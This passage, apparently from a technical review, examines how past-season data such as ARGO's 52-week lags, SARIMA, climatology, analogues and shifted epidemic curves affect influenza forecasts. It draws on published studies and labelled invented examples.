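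ARGO performed worse than the simpler combination only in the 2009 pandemic, partly because it used past values as inputs. In the week ending May 2, 2009, as the new virus began to spread, the lags pulled ARGO's estimate toward the level of an ordinary spring, making it too low. A week later, the refitted model had shifted some weight from the lags to the searches, and the estimate recovered. The regression minimizes squared errors, so one week with a large error can change the weights that quickly.

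Search data caused the opposite failure at the height of the 2012–13 season, when people searched for influenza far more than the level of illness warranted. ARGO missed the peak by one week, and Google Flu Trends by about four. Using past ILI values as inputs therefore limits the error from a surge of public anxiety, but it slows the model's response when an epidemic departs from the usual pattern.

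### Whether seasonality explains the gain

Yang, Santillana and Kou credit much of ARGO's accuracy to combining seasonal information with weekly reweighting of the search terms. Their results cannot confirm that the seasonal information helps, because ARGO adds both 49 lags and 100 search terms to the three-lag model, and the table shows only their combined effect.

Running the model with all 52 lags but no searches, and again with the searches but only three lags, would separate the effect of the lags from that of the searches. The second run would directly measure what the older weeks add. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes either run. Benchmarks with few lags were common in this literature. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, for example, compared a model that included Google Flu Trends with one built from three past ILI values and two past errors.

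The paper tests the lags as a group by comparing ARGO with an earlier method by Santillana and others, which also reweights search terms every week but has no lags. The earlier method scored 0.915 and ARGO scored 0.608, a third lower, so past ILI values clearly helped at the national level. But the 52 lags include last week's ILI, which is by far the most informative past value, so all or most of the improvement could have come from the last few weeks.

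The paper also reports the correlation between each model's week-to-week changes and the real ones. It was 0.690 for the search-only method, 0.758 for ARGO, and only 0.385 for the model with three lags alone. ARGO's ability to follow rises and falls therefore came mostly from the search data, while the lags mainly kept its estimates near the right level.

The weights offer some support for seasonality. The supplement by Yang, Santillana and Kou charts every weight for every week. Last week's ILI has a strong effect throughout, and the authors conclude that values from half a year and a year earlier could provide further information. A lag of half a year can carry a seasonal signal because ILI in July tends to be low when ILI in January is high. However, a nonzero weight shows only that an input helped to fit the 104 weeks in the window. Testing whether it also improved estimates for new weeks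 requires comparing the model's estimates with and without it.

### Fifty-two lags without searches in Boston

*Accurate Influenza Monitoring and Forecasting Using Novel Internet Data Streams* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) includes the missing comparison, but for a single city. The study adapted ARGO to estimate ILI's share of emergency department visits in greater Boston. One benchmark was a lasso that used only the previous 52 weeks of values and, like ARGO, was fitted on a moving two-year window. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points for the current-week estimate.

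| Period | Flat baseline | 52 lags | 52 lags and Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 season | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.247 |
| 2015–16 season | 0.202 | 0.217 | 0.161 |
| 2016–17 season | 0.219 | 0.229 | 0.188 |
| September 2012–May 2016 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.206 |

With 52 weekly lags and no searches, the model's error was 14 percent higher than that of the flat baseline, which uses only last week's value, and it was higher in four of five seasons. Adding Google searches cut the error by about a third, and replacing the searches with clinical records from the company athenahealth lowered it slightly further, to 0.195.

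The result is surprising because the flat baseline is a special case of the 52-lag model, with a weight of 1 on lag 1 and zero on the rest. One likely cause is the penalty, which removes some weights and shrinks the others. A smaller weight on lag 1 pulls every estimate toward the average. If average ILI is 2 percent and last week's was 5 percent, a weight of 0.95 on lag 1 gives 4.85 percent, while a weight of 0.85 gives 4.55 percent. The flat baseline has no such bias near a peak.

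The previous year's values may have added to the error in 2012–13, this model's worst season. National ILI had changed only about a third as much from week to week the previous winter, so the seasonal lags would have pointed to a much quieter season than the one that occurred.

Lu and colleagues also scored models that use one data source and appear to have no lags. For the current week, adding the 52 lags lowered the mean squared error by 13 percent for both the search model and the clinical-record model. This reduction comes from all the lags together, including recent ones, and is much smaller than at the national level. For the following week, the lags reduced the error of the clinical-record model by 10 percent but more than doubled that of the search model. In the model that combined all the data sources, most of the long lags had weights at or near zero, while last week's value was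 useful for estimating the current week.

Boston's data are noisier than the national series, and the study covers only five seasons. Still, it shows that a model with 52 lags fitted on two years of data can do worse than no model at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ARGO succeeded because of its seasonal lags.

### States and Latin American countries

Two larger studies use the same 52-lag benchmark but don't report the flat baseline alongside it. In *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data*, Lu, Hattab and colleagues (2019) fitted ARGO separately in 37 states, using the 52 lags, search data and athenahealth's clinical records. Over three seasons, ARGO had a lower RMSE than the lags alone in 83 of the 111 combinations of state and season, but a lower average percentage error in only 47.

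The two measures disagree because RMSE depends mostly on the weeks when ILI is high, while percentage error gives as much weight to quiet weeks. The current data thus helped most during epidemics, and past values were enough when ILI was low. But ILI also changes least from week to week when it is low, so repeating the last value would work well then too, and the result does not show that the seasonal lags were useful.

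In the same study, Lu and colleagues combined each state's 52 lags with ILI from the 36 other states, for the current week and the three weeks before. The current week's figures did not yet exist, so they used ARGO's estimates instead. This model beat ARGO in about half the states. A rule that picked whichever of the two had done better in the last one to three weeks lowered the RMSE in all but eight states. Other states' recent data could therefore improve a model that already had a full year of the state's own history.

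Clemente, Lu and Santillana (2019), in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, compared ARGO with a model that used only the 52 weekly lags in eight Latin American countries from 2012 to 2016. They estimated the weekly number of specimens that laboratories processed for influenza. Adding search data reduced the RMSE by 33 percent in Brazil, 24 percent in Mexico, 16 percent in Peru and 9 percent in Chile. It brought no improvement in Bolivia or in Uruguay, where many weeks of data were missing.

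The study's figures on peak timing bear more directly on seasonality. If the seasonal lags worked as intended, the model's estimates would rise more slowly as the usual peak approached and would sometimes peak early. With the 52 lags alone, the estimated peak came late for 30 of 39 epidemics, on time for seven and early for two. A model that mostly repeated recent values would behave similarly, since it would reach each peak at least a week late. With searches added, the peak was late for 24, on time for 10 and early for five. Some lateness is inevitable when peak dates vary by several weeks, but a strong seasonal signal should have produced more than two early estimates with the lags alone.

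### Clinical records and longer horizons

Seasonal lags might matter more for forecasts than for estimates of the current week. Search data reflect current illness, so they become less useful as the horizon grows, while last year's pattern remains just as available. Yang, Santillana and colleagues (2017), in *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting*, extended ARGO to forecast up to three weeks ahead. They used 52 lags, 129 search terms and three measures from athenahealth's records, and fitted separate weights for each horizon. For forecasts one or more weeks ahead, the 52 lags include both the same calendar week last year and the week before it, so the model can use last year's rate of change as well as its level.

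The benchmark had four lags. The table gives RMSE relative to the flat baseline for two periods. The authors fixed the model's design before looking at data from the second period.

| Horizon | Four lags, July 2013–February 2015 | ARGO, July 2013–February 2015 | Four lags, February 2015–July 2016 | ARGO, February 2015–July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current week | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 week | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
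| 2 weeks | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 weeks | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

In the first period, ARGO's error was 67 percent lower than that of the four-lag benchmark for the current week and 49 percent lower three weeks ahead. Searches and clinical records alone can't easily explain an advantage that lasts so long, so seasonality may also contribute. In the second period, the advantage fell from 62 percent to 10 percent over the same horizons, as expected if the model's strength lies in current data. The second period is the cleaner test, but it covers little more than one season. Because the benchmark lacks both the older lags and the new data sources, the comparison can't show which of them reduced the error in either period.

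Yang and colleagues deliberately took the 52 lags and the two-year window from the original ARGO paper without testing alternatives, because tuning these choices on the data would have risked overfitting. Their extension therefore provides no new evidence that 52 lags are better than four.

### Regional and state models with fewer lags

The later versions for smaller areas moved away from local seasonal lags. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) estimates ILI in the ten federal regions with a two-step model, ARGO2. The first step makes a rough estimate for each region from regional searches only. *Incorporating Connectivity among Internet Search Data for Enhanced Influenza-like Illness Tracking* (Ning, Hussain and Wang, 2023) states that this step leaves out the autoregressive terms.

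The second step starts from last week's ILI in the region and predicts the change since then. It uses last week's change, the gap between the search estimate and last week's ILI, and the gap between ARGO's national estimate and last week's ILI. Suppose a region's ILI was 2.0 percent last week, up 0.2 points from the week before, and that the search estimate is now 2.5 percent and the national estimate is 2.4 percent. The three inputs are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. With invented weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted change is 0.27 points and the estimate is about 2.3 percent. The model does this for all ten regions at once, so that a change in one region can affect the estimates for the others.

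Seasonality enters the regional model only through the national estimate, which still has the 52 lags. Ning and colleagues found that the model's mean squared error from 2009 to 2018, averaged over the regions, was 36 percent lower than the flat baseline's. The error of a model with one lag for every region was 8 percent lower. In the severe 2017–18 season, after they had fixed the method, their model's error was 58 percent lower than the baseline's. A regional model can therefore do well without a region's own seasonal lags, although they did not test whether adding them would help.

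Taking the seasonal signal from national data makes sense because regional ILI comes from fewer clinics and is noisier, so two years of it give an even less reliable weight on lag 52. Yang, Ning and Kou, in *Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State Level Influenza Epidemics*, take the same approach for 49 states, the District of Columbia and New York City. They argue that the national and regional estimates carry the seasonal pattern all the states share, and that using them lowers the risk of overfitting.

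From October 2014 to March 2020, their model beat the flat baseline in all 51 places, with a mean squared error 28 percent lower on average than that of the best alternative. The 2019 state model by Lu and colleagues, which used 52 lags for each state, failed to beat the baseline in many of the 37 states it covered. The newer model also handles searches and links between states differently, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the lags alone. Seasonal lags remain in these models only through the national ARGO estimate, and the published comparisons do not include a version that replaces it with a national model with fewer lags.

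## Week of the season and the shape of past epidemics as inputs

A 52-week lag compares the present with a single week of last season. Forecasters can use more of the record by matching on date, with data from the same time of year in every earlier season, or on shape, with past epidemics that developed like the current one. The choice matters most when a season runs early or late, because matching by date then compares weeks at different stages of the epidemic. Matching by shape can allow for the shift, but only if forecasters can estimate its size from the first weeks of the season.

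### Seasonal differencing

The simplest way to use the date is to subtract last year's value. If *y*(*t*) is the value in week *t*, the seasonal difference *y*(*t*) − *y*(*t*−52) shows how far this season is running above or below the last. A SARIMA model (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) forecasts these differences and adds last year's values back. A basic version has one weight, φ:

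*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t*−52) = φ × [*y*(*t*−1) − *y*(*t*−53)] + error

Suppose a state had 400 admissions last week and 300 in the same week a year earlier, a gap of 100. With φ = 0.8, the forecast gap for this week is 80, so if the state had 360 admissions in this week last year, the forecast is 440. The gap shrinks to 64 the week after and 51 the week after that. As the horizon grows, the forecast approaches last year's curve.

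The general form is

φ(*B*) Φ(*B*⁵²) (1 − *B*)ᵈ (1 − *B*⁵²)ᴰ *y*(*t*) = θ(*B*) Θ(*B*⁵²) ε(*t*)

Here *B* shifts the series back by one week and *B*⁵² by 52 weeks, so (1 − *B*⁵²)*y*(*t*) is the seasonal difference. The exponents *d* and *D* are the numbers of ordinary and seasonal differences. The terms φ and Φ contain the weights on earlier values, and θ and Θ contain the weights on earlier errors, ε. With *d* = *D* = 1 and all weights set to zero, the forecast is last week's value plus the change into the same week last year, a rule that ARGO's 52 lags could only approximate.

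The seasonal error term Θ bases the forecast on several past seasons. In a model with one seasonal difference and a seasonal error weight of 0.6, the forecast gives last year a weight of 0.4, the year before 0.24 and the year before that 0.14. This reduces the influence of one odd season, but it needs a long record, and each seasonal difference uses up a year of data. At the start of 2024–25, NHSN admissions had two ordinary past seasons, so differencing would have left one season for estimating the weights.

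Saha, Woo and Rennert (2026), in *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts*, used SARIMA as a benchmark for weekly influenza admissions in South Carolina from November 2025 to February 2026. Its average error was 92 admissions one week ahead and 338 four weeks ahead. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had errors of 57 and 159. The forest also used current data from local hospitals, so the gap does not measure the value of seasonal differencing alone. But the steep growth of SARIMA's error is consistent with a timing problem, because the previous season peaked in February and this one's main wave peaked in late December.

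ARIMA models remain in use. In February 2026, CDC (2026) included one named NIH-Flu_ARIMA among FluSight's national forecasts.

### Sine waves, season weeks and holidays

A model can also take the date itself as an input. The week number is awkward for this purpose, because it jumps from 52 to 1 at New Year, in the middle of the influenza season. Saha and colleagues replaced it with two Fourier terms, a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year:

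*S*(*t*) = sin(2π × week / 52)  and  *C*(*t*) = cos(2π × week / 52)

The sine and cosine of the week of the year are 0 and 1 in week 52, 0.12 and 0.99 in week 1, and 0 and −1 in week 26. Weeks on either side of New Year therefore have nearly the same inputs, while midsummer has the opposite cosine.

In an ordinary regression, the two terms add up to one smooth wave. Simpson, Alarcon Falconi and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating calendar effects to predict influenza seasonality in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, used this equation to estimate when influenza peaks:

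ln(expected count) = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂ sin(2π*t* / 52.25) + β₃ cos(2π*t* / 52.25)

The weights β₂ and β₃ set the height and timing of the wave. If they are equal and positive, the peak comes an eighth of a year, or 6.5 weeks, after the cosine's highest point. Adding pairs of terms with two or three cycles a year allows the curve to rise faster than it falls. Apart from the slow trend in β₁*t*, the fitted wave is the same every year, so on its own it contains no information about the current season.

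Fourier terms are more useful in a model that can combine them with recent values. Saha and colleagues fed them into sets of decision trees, which can produce different forecasts from the same number of admissions in autumn and spring. Season week serves the same purpose, and it does not jump at New Year because the count starts in August. Flusion uses both season week and distance from Christmas as inputs.

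Forecasting models need separate inputs for holidays because holidays change what gets reported. Simpson and colleagues studied 2,378 influenza tests from 2004 to 2009 at a Milwaukee laboratory that served the area around a university. During the university's winter break, the number of tests was 31 percent of what would be expected from the weather and time of year, and among people aged 5 to 24 it was 14 percent. Much of this drop may reflect students leaving the city. A forecaster predicting reported numbers must allow for such drops whatever their cause.

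A 52-week lag can misalign moving holidays. Thanksgiving fell on November 28 in 2024, and 52 weeks before that was November 30, 2023, a week after the 2023 holiday. A seasonal difference for Thanksgiving week of 2024 therefore compares a holiday week with an ordinary one.

### Climatological forecasts

A climatological forecast uses only data from past seasons. *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (Shemetov and Weber, 2025) describes the version that Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group used for influenza admissions. To forecast the third week of January for one state, the model collects that state's admissions from within three weeks of the same date in each past season. The quantiles of these values are the forecast.

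The seven-week window supplies more values but blurs the peak, because a window centered on the usual peak week includes lower weeks on both sides. Delphi left out 2020–21 and 2021–22, which the pandemic had distorted, so each state had two past seasons in 2024–25. A window held only 14 values from which to estimate the 23 quantiles that FluSight requires. The lowest and highest quantiles could be little more than the smallest and largest of those values, so the forecast gave almost no probability to a season worse than the previous two.

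A second Delphi model pools all states. It converts admissions to rates, takes quantiles across all states and scales them back to each state's population. The pool holds about 700 values, but they come from the same two winters, so they add much more information about differences between states than between seasons. According to its documentation, the *climatological_forecaster* function in Delphi's public software gives each place its own central estimate for the time of year but by default uses the same spread around it for all places.

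### Mixing climatology with the recent trend

Climatology has no information about the current season, while a trend based on recent weeks becomes less reliable as the horizon grows. Delphi combined them. Its trend model extends a straight line through the last four weeks, and the weight on climatology depends on both the horizon and the quantile. Delphi's *Models used* states that the weight rises from 5 percent for the week just past to 90 percent for the farthest week. It also rises from 10 percent at the median to 100 percent at the 1 and 99 percent quantiles. Delphi multiplies the two weights, which gives climatology these shares:

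| | Median | 1% and 99% quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Week just past | 0.5% | 5% |
| Farthest week | 9% | 90% |

Suppose that, for the farthest week, the trend model has a median of 1,000 admissions and a 99 percent quantile of 1,600, while climatology has 500 and 3,000. If climatology gets 9 percent of the weight at the median and 90 percent at the 99 percent quantile, and the trend model gets the rest, the combined median is 955 and the combined 99 percent quantile is 2,860. The center of the forecast follows the recent trend, and past seasons mostly determine how wide the range is.

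### Training on matching weeks

Delphi's third use of the date is less direct. Its autoregressive model takes only this week's and last week's values as inputs, but Delphi fits its weights to data from the same time of year. For a forecast made in early December, the training data are the weeks within about four weeks of that date, in the current season and each past one.

Fitting the regression only to weeks near the same time of year lets its weights change with the season. Suppose admissions typically grow by 30 percent a week in early December and shrink by 20 percent a week in late February. A regression fitted to the whole year uses one set of weights for both periods, so its forecasts end up close to the flat baseline. A regression fitted only to weeks around early December can have weights that produce growth. It uses past seasons to estimate how epidemics develop at that date and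 takes the current level from the current season.

Shemetov and Weber report that this training window greatly improved the model, while adding more lags helped little. Delphi also tried three other seasonal inputs: indicators for whether a week falls before, during or after the usual peak period; the main patterns shared by past seasons, extracted with principal component analysis; and the climatological median for the target week. The training window did best. The principal components did not help, although the group spent a week looking for a programming error and could not rule one out. This ranking comes from tests on a single season, 2023–24.

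Two winters of hospital records are also little data for fitting weights, even with all states combined. Delphi therefore put older data from ILI+ and FluSurv-NET on a common scale with the hospital data and added them to the training set. A second version of the model used emergency department visits as an extra input, but it could not use the older series because the emergency data covered only recent years.

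### Delphi's results in 2024–25

The 2024–25 season was a hard test because it was larger and longer than the two before it. Delphi divided each state's season into rising, peak, and declining phases. The peak phase runs from the first to the last week in which admissions were at least half of the state's maximum. In the median state, it lasted from January 4 to March 1.

Both purely climatological models scored noticeably worse than most others, as did the linear trend alone and FluSight's flat baseline. The climatological models' errors were similar at every horizon, as expected, because these models ignore current data. The pooled version's 90 percent intervals contained about 90 percent of outcomes, but its forecasts were otherwise inaccurate, so the intervals were not very informative.

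The mix of climatology and trend was competitive while admissions were rising, though each did badly alone. It fell behind at the peak and during the decline. Delphi attributes this to the season's unusual height and length. The linear trend was usually close in these later phases but occasionally very wrong, and climatological tails can only partly correct those errors. All the models had about twice as much error at the peak as in other phases.

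According to Delphi, its models' main fault was predicting the downturn far too early. Its autoregressive models did this more than the combination it submitted, and the better models from other teams did it too. One possible reason is that both past epidemics in the hospital data had peaked in December, so the training data for late January came from epidemics that were already shrinking, whereas the 2025 peak came in February. Older ILI+ and FluSurv-NET seasons with February peaks should have reduced this bias, but the version with emergency department data did not use them.

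The overall scores are less informative about seasonal methods than the scores by phase. On the FluSight dashboard, Delphi's submitted forecasts had an average WIS of 139.7, just better than the FluSight ensemble's 140.8, and the best model, PSI-PROF, had 128.6. In Delphi's own calculation, which gives somewhat different numbers, its best models scored between 124 and 132, with the submitted forecasts ahead of the rest. The standard deviation of the scores was larger than their average, so differences this small are weak evidence for any one design.

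Delphi also changed its forecasting model during the season. It began on November 21 with a plain average of climatology and trend, which overestimated COVID-19 admissions in states without a winter wave. It adopted the weighted mix a week later, added the matching-weeks model on December 11 and added the version with emergency department data on January 15. In a test, that last model had about 20 percent less error when given the final revised admissions than when given the data available at the time. Late and incomplete reporting therefore affected Delphi's error more than the choice among its best models did.

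### Forecasting from similar seasons

The method of analogues looks for past epidemics that resemble the current one and uses what happened next as the forecast. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, used it as a baseline for 42 neighborhoods. They correlated the current season's ILI+ so far with the same weeks of each past outbreak and discarded outbreaks with a negative correlation. The forecast was the average of the remaining outbreaks' later weeks, weighted in proportion to their correlations.

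The table applies the procedure to three invented seasons, in weekly admissions per 100,000 people. Week 4 is the latest observation.

| Season | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | ? | ? | | |
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.503 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |

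The forecast is 0.503 × 20 + 0.497 × 5 = 12.5 for week 5 and 12.0 for week 6. The jump from 7 to 12.5 is mostly an artifact. Season A was twice as large as the current season throughout, but it counts as a perfect match because correlation does not depend on scale. Rescaling both past seasons to the current value of 7 before averaging gives forecasts of 10.8 and 13.3.

The weights are also nearly equal, although A was about to peak and B had barely begun. Almost any two rising series have a high correlation, so early in a season this method can rule out an epidemic that is already falling but can hardly distinguish between those still rising. After rescaling, season A implies 8 admissions in week 6 and season B implies 18.7, so their average matches neither season.

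In the New York study, forecasts from a transmission model largely outperformed the analogues. One week before the predicted start of an outbreak, the transmission forecasts were within a week of the actual start 82 percent of the time. The analogues did worse even though they could draw on later outbreaks, which would be impossible in real-time forecasting. But the record included only seven outbreaks, two of which were waves of the 2009 pandemic and two incomplete, so good matches were scarce. The result may not generalize to longer records. In FluSight's ILI seasons, Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than transmission models.

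### Shifting and stretching past curves

A past epidemic may have the same shape as the current one but a different date or height, so Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2014), in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, adjusted past curves before comparing them with the current season. They used 15 past seasons of ILI data, excluding 2009–10, to forecast the 2013–14 season.

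The method first smooths each past season to remove noise. It then creates a large number of possible curves for the current season. For each one, it draws a past shape at random, and then a peak week, a peak height, a pace and a noise level. The peak weeks range roughly from week 51 to week 10 and the heights from 2 to 8 percent, as in the past seasons. The pace stretches or compresses the curve by up to a quarter. If *f* is the smoothed past curve and *b* is CDC's baseline, the new curve in week *i* is

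*b* + [(θ − *b*) / (max *f* − *b*)] × [*f*((*i* − μ)/ν + *m*) − *b*]

where μ is the new peak week, θ the new height, ν the pace and *m* the week in which the old curve peaked. Suppose the old season peaked at 4 percent, the baseline is 2 percent, and the draw moves the peak three weeks earlier and raises it to 6 percent. Two weeks before its peak, the old curve stood at 3 percent, 1 point above the baseline. The new curve is 2 points above the baseline, or 4 percent, two weeks before its own earlier peak. With a pace of 1.25, it would reach 4 percent two and a half weeks before the peak.

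Each curve is then weighted by how well it fits the season so far. With normally distributed noise, the weight falls quickly as the errors grow. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and there are four weeks of data, a curve that misses every week by 0.1 points has about 55 times the weight of one that misses by 0.3. The weighted curves give a probability distribution for any later week, and for the start, peak and length of the season.

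Small differences in fit produce such large differences in weight that one past season can dominate the forecast. Brooks and colleagues call this latching. In mid-January 2014, the forecast consisted mainly of altered versions of the 2006–07 curve, which had a smaller peak around the holidays and a larger one in early February. The 2013–14 season had already peaked, but the forecasts kept predicting another peak until late in the season. Moving and rescaling the curves gives the method more candidates, but it could not prevent latching with only 15 original shapes.

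Holidays cause another difficulty. The share of visits for ILI jumps around Christmas partly because other visits fall, as they do at Thanksgiving. When the method shifts a past curve by three weeks, the jump shifts too and no longer falls at Christmas. Smoothing also removes some of the jump, and Brooks and colleagues attribute their low early forecasts of the 2013–14 peak to the missing holiday effect.

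To test the method more widely, they left out each past season in turn and forecast it from the others. In most weeks, the errors for the start, peak week, peak height and length were similar to or lower than those of the best simple alternative. The alternatives included the average of the other seasons, nearest-neighbor matching and the same framework with theoretical epidemic curves. The test was easier than real forecasting because it used final ILI figures and allowed later seasons to inform forecasts of earlier ones. It also scored features of whole seasons, and an advantage in predicting the peak week may not carry over to forecasting admissions two weeks ahead.

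### From past timing to a transmission model in Santiago

A forecaster can also use only the timing of past epidemics. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (Henríquez, Báez and colleagues, 2026) does this for children's hospital admissions with acute respiratory infections, many of them due to RSV, at four hospitals in Santiago, Chile. The model smooths the daily admissions and issues an alert when growth is accelerating fastest. It then predicts the peak date by adding the average number of days between alert and peak in past years to the alert date. If the alert comes on May 7 and the average gap is 32 days, the predicted peak is June 8.

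As the season develops, the prediction moves toward that of a seasonal transmission model fitted to the admissions so far. According to the paper's text, the weight on past timing declines to zero by the usual peak date, but the printed formula makes it rise from zero to one. The text matches the purpose of the method, so the formula probably has the two weights reversed. Past seasons also affect the transmission model, because its fitting procedure penalizes peaks far from the historical date or height.

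A month before one hospital's 2023 peak on June 8, the model predicted a peak on June 6, give or take eight days. At another hospital, the prediction made two weeks before the peak was May 25, almost four weeks too early. In 2024, when many infants received a new antibody against RSV, the predictions for two hospitals were about three weeks late. Over the seasons from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020 and 2021, the average error in the peak date ranged from 8.5 to 15 days across the hospitals. The study's tables do not give the error of a forecast that uses each hospital's average peak date, so it is unclear how much the alert adds.

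The height of the peak was harder to predict. The model gives no estimate until growth has begun to slow, and Henríquez and colleagues consider its estimates reliable only in the last 7 to 10 days before the peak. The average error was still 7 to 9 admissions a day, at hospitals where admissions peaked at 7 to 20 a day in 2023 and 2024.

### When the season comes three weeks early

To see how the methods respond to an early season, suppose every past season followed the same curve. Weekly admissions per 100,000 rose through 0.7, 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.5, 5 and 7 to a peak of 8 in the third week of January, then fell to 7 and 5. This year the same curve runs three weeks early and peaks at the end of December. The table gives two-week-ahead forecasts made in mid-December, when admissions are at 5, and at the peak.

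| Method | Forecast made two weeks before the peak | Forecast made at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Flat baseline | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Past value for the same week | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Seasonal difference, φ = 0.8 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Last year's growth rate | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| Past curve moved three weeks | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Without a window, climatology forecasts the past value for the same week. The New York method of analogues gives the same forecast here because it also compares seasons by calendar week. In mid-December, this forecast is below even the current level. Delphi observed that its own climatological model was also not very effective when a season peaked at an unusual time.

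The seasonal difference starts from the right level, so it does better before the peak. It fails at the peak because last year's admissions were still rising at that date. Applying last year's growth rate makes this error much larger, since it multiplies an already high number by the growth rate of an early-stage epidemic.

Delphi's matching-weeks model should err in the same direction but by less. Its training data would show growth in late December, but its two recent values can show that admissions are no longer accelerating. This is the reverse of 2024–25, when the epidemic came later than in the previous two seasons and the models predicted the downturn too early. The center of the mix of climatology and trend would keep rising with the trend, and the mix's upper quantiles would allow for error only if some past season had been as high at that date.

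Moving the past curve gives a perfect forecast only because the invented season is an exact copy. Nearest-neighbor matching would also find the right weeks, since it can look for similar stretches of data at any date. The Santiago method would adjust its predicted peak date too, because the alert would come three weeks early. Brooks and colleagues' method can move the peak only within the range of weeks in which past peaks occurred, and the ILI peak of November 2022 would have fallen outside that range.

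Recognizing the shift in time is harder. By mid-December, the current season has gone through 2.3, 3.5 and 5. A season with the usual timing but 3.4 times the usual size would have gone through 2.4, 3.4 and 5.1. The two are almost impossible to tell apart in noisy data, but the early season peaks at 8 in two weeks and the large one at 27 in five. Only a slowdown in growth distinguishes them, and it appears shortly before the earlier peak. Until then, the forecast depends on assumptions about how high and how early a season can peak, which come from the same few past seasons.

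## How much past seasons improve forecasts one to four weeks ahead

Data from past seasons add little to a forecast for next week but can noticeably improve one for three or four weeks ahead. The size of this gain is less certain than its direction, because FluSight's scores compare whole models with a simple baseline, and a good model differs from the baseline in many ways besides its use of past seasons. Only a few studies have run the same model with and without past-season data.

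### Why the gain should grow with the horizon

Suppose that the logarithm of a state's weekly admissions is the usual level for that week of the year plus a departure peculiar to the current season. Departures fade slowly. If on average 90 percent of this week's departure is still there next week, then 81 percent remains after two weeks, 73 percent after three and 66 percent after four. The best forecast *h* weeks ahead is

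(usual level in week *t* + *h*) + 0.9ʰ × (departure in week *t*)

Past seasons give the usual level for each week, and the latest value shows how far the current season is from it. The usual level changes little in one week, so repeating the latest value as next week's forecast loses little accuracy. After four weeks, the usual level may have changed a lot, and the departure from it has shrunk by a third.

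The table gives the RMSE for an invented case in which departures have a standard deviation of 1 and the usual level rises by 0.2 a week, as it might in late autumn.

| Forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Seasonal baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Reduction from the flat baseline | 11% | 20% | 28% | 35% |

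Delphi followed the same reasoning when it combined climatology with the recent trend in 2024–25. Real gains should be smaller than these, because forecasters must estimate the usual level from a few seasons, and because a model that follows the recent trend beats the flat baseline without using past seasons.

Near the peak, the recent trend becomes misleading. After six weeks of growth, admissions seem likely to grow for a seventh, and the date is one of the few signs that they may not. It is a weak sign, since the timing of the peak varies by several weeks from season to season.

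### How the baseline changes what counts as skill

Suppose a model in the same invented case has an RMSE of 0.60 one week ahead and 1.05 four weeks ahead. It is 40 percent better than the seasonal baseline at one week but 5 percent worse at four. Against the flat baseline, it is 22 percent worse at one week but 9 percent better at four. The horizon at which the model appears to have skill therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

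A demanding test would use both a seasonal baseline, which is easy to beat for next week, and a flat baseline, which is easy to beat for next month. The large FluSight comparisons have mostly used one at a time, with a seasonal baseline for the ILI seasons and a flat one since 2021–22. When FluSight switched to hospital admissions, the series was too new to provide a seasonal baseline.

### Results against the seasonal baseline

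In the largest comparison from the ILI years, *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019) scored 22 models from five institutions on the seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. Each model's score was the average probability it gave to values near the outcome. One week ahead, 15 of the 22 models beat the seasonal baseline in at least six of the seven seasons. Four weeks ahead, only 7 did. The model that did best across these horizons scored 0.55 at one week, 0.44 at two, 0.36 at three and 0.31 at four. Because of the reporting delay, "four weeks ahead" was only two weeks after the forecast date.

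The decline is easiest to see in a single season. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 14 models on a similar scale, on which 1 is a perfect forecast. The table gives its national results.

| Horizon | Historical average | Median team | FluSight ensemble | Models that beat the historical average |
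|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 9 |
| 2 weeks | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 7 |
| 3 weeks | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 6 |
| 4 weeks | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 3 |

The historical average ignores the current season, so its score hardly changes with the horizon. For forecasts three or more weeks ahead, the typical team would have scored better by submitting the historical average instead of its own forecast. This was true even though the season started and peaked later than earlier ones, which made it harder to predict from a historical average.

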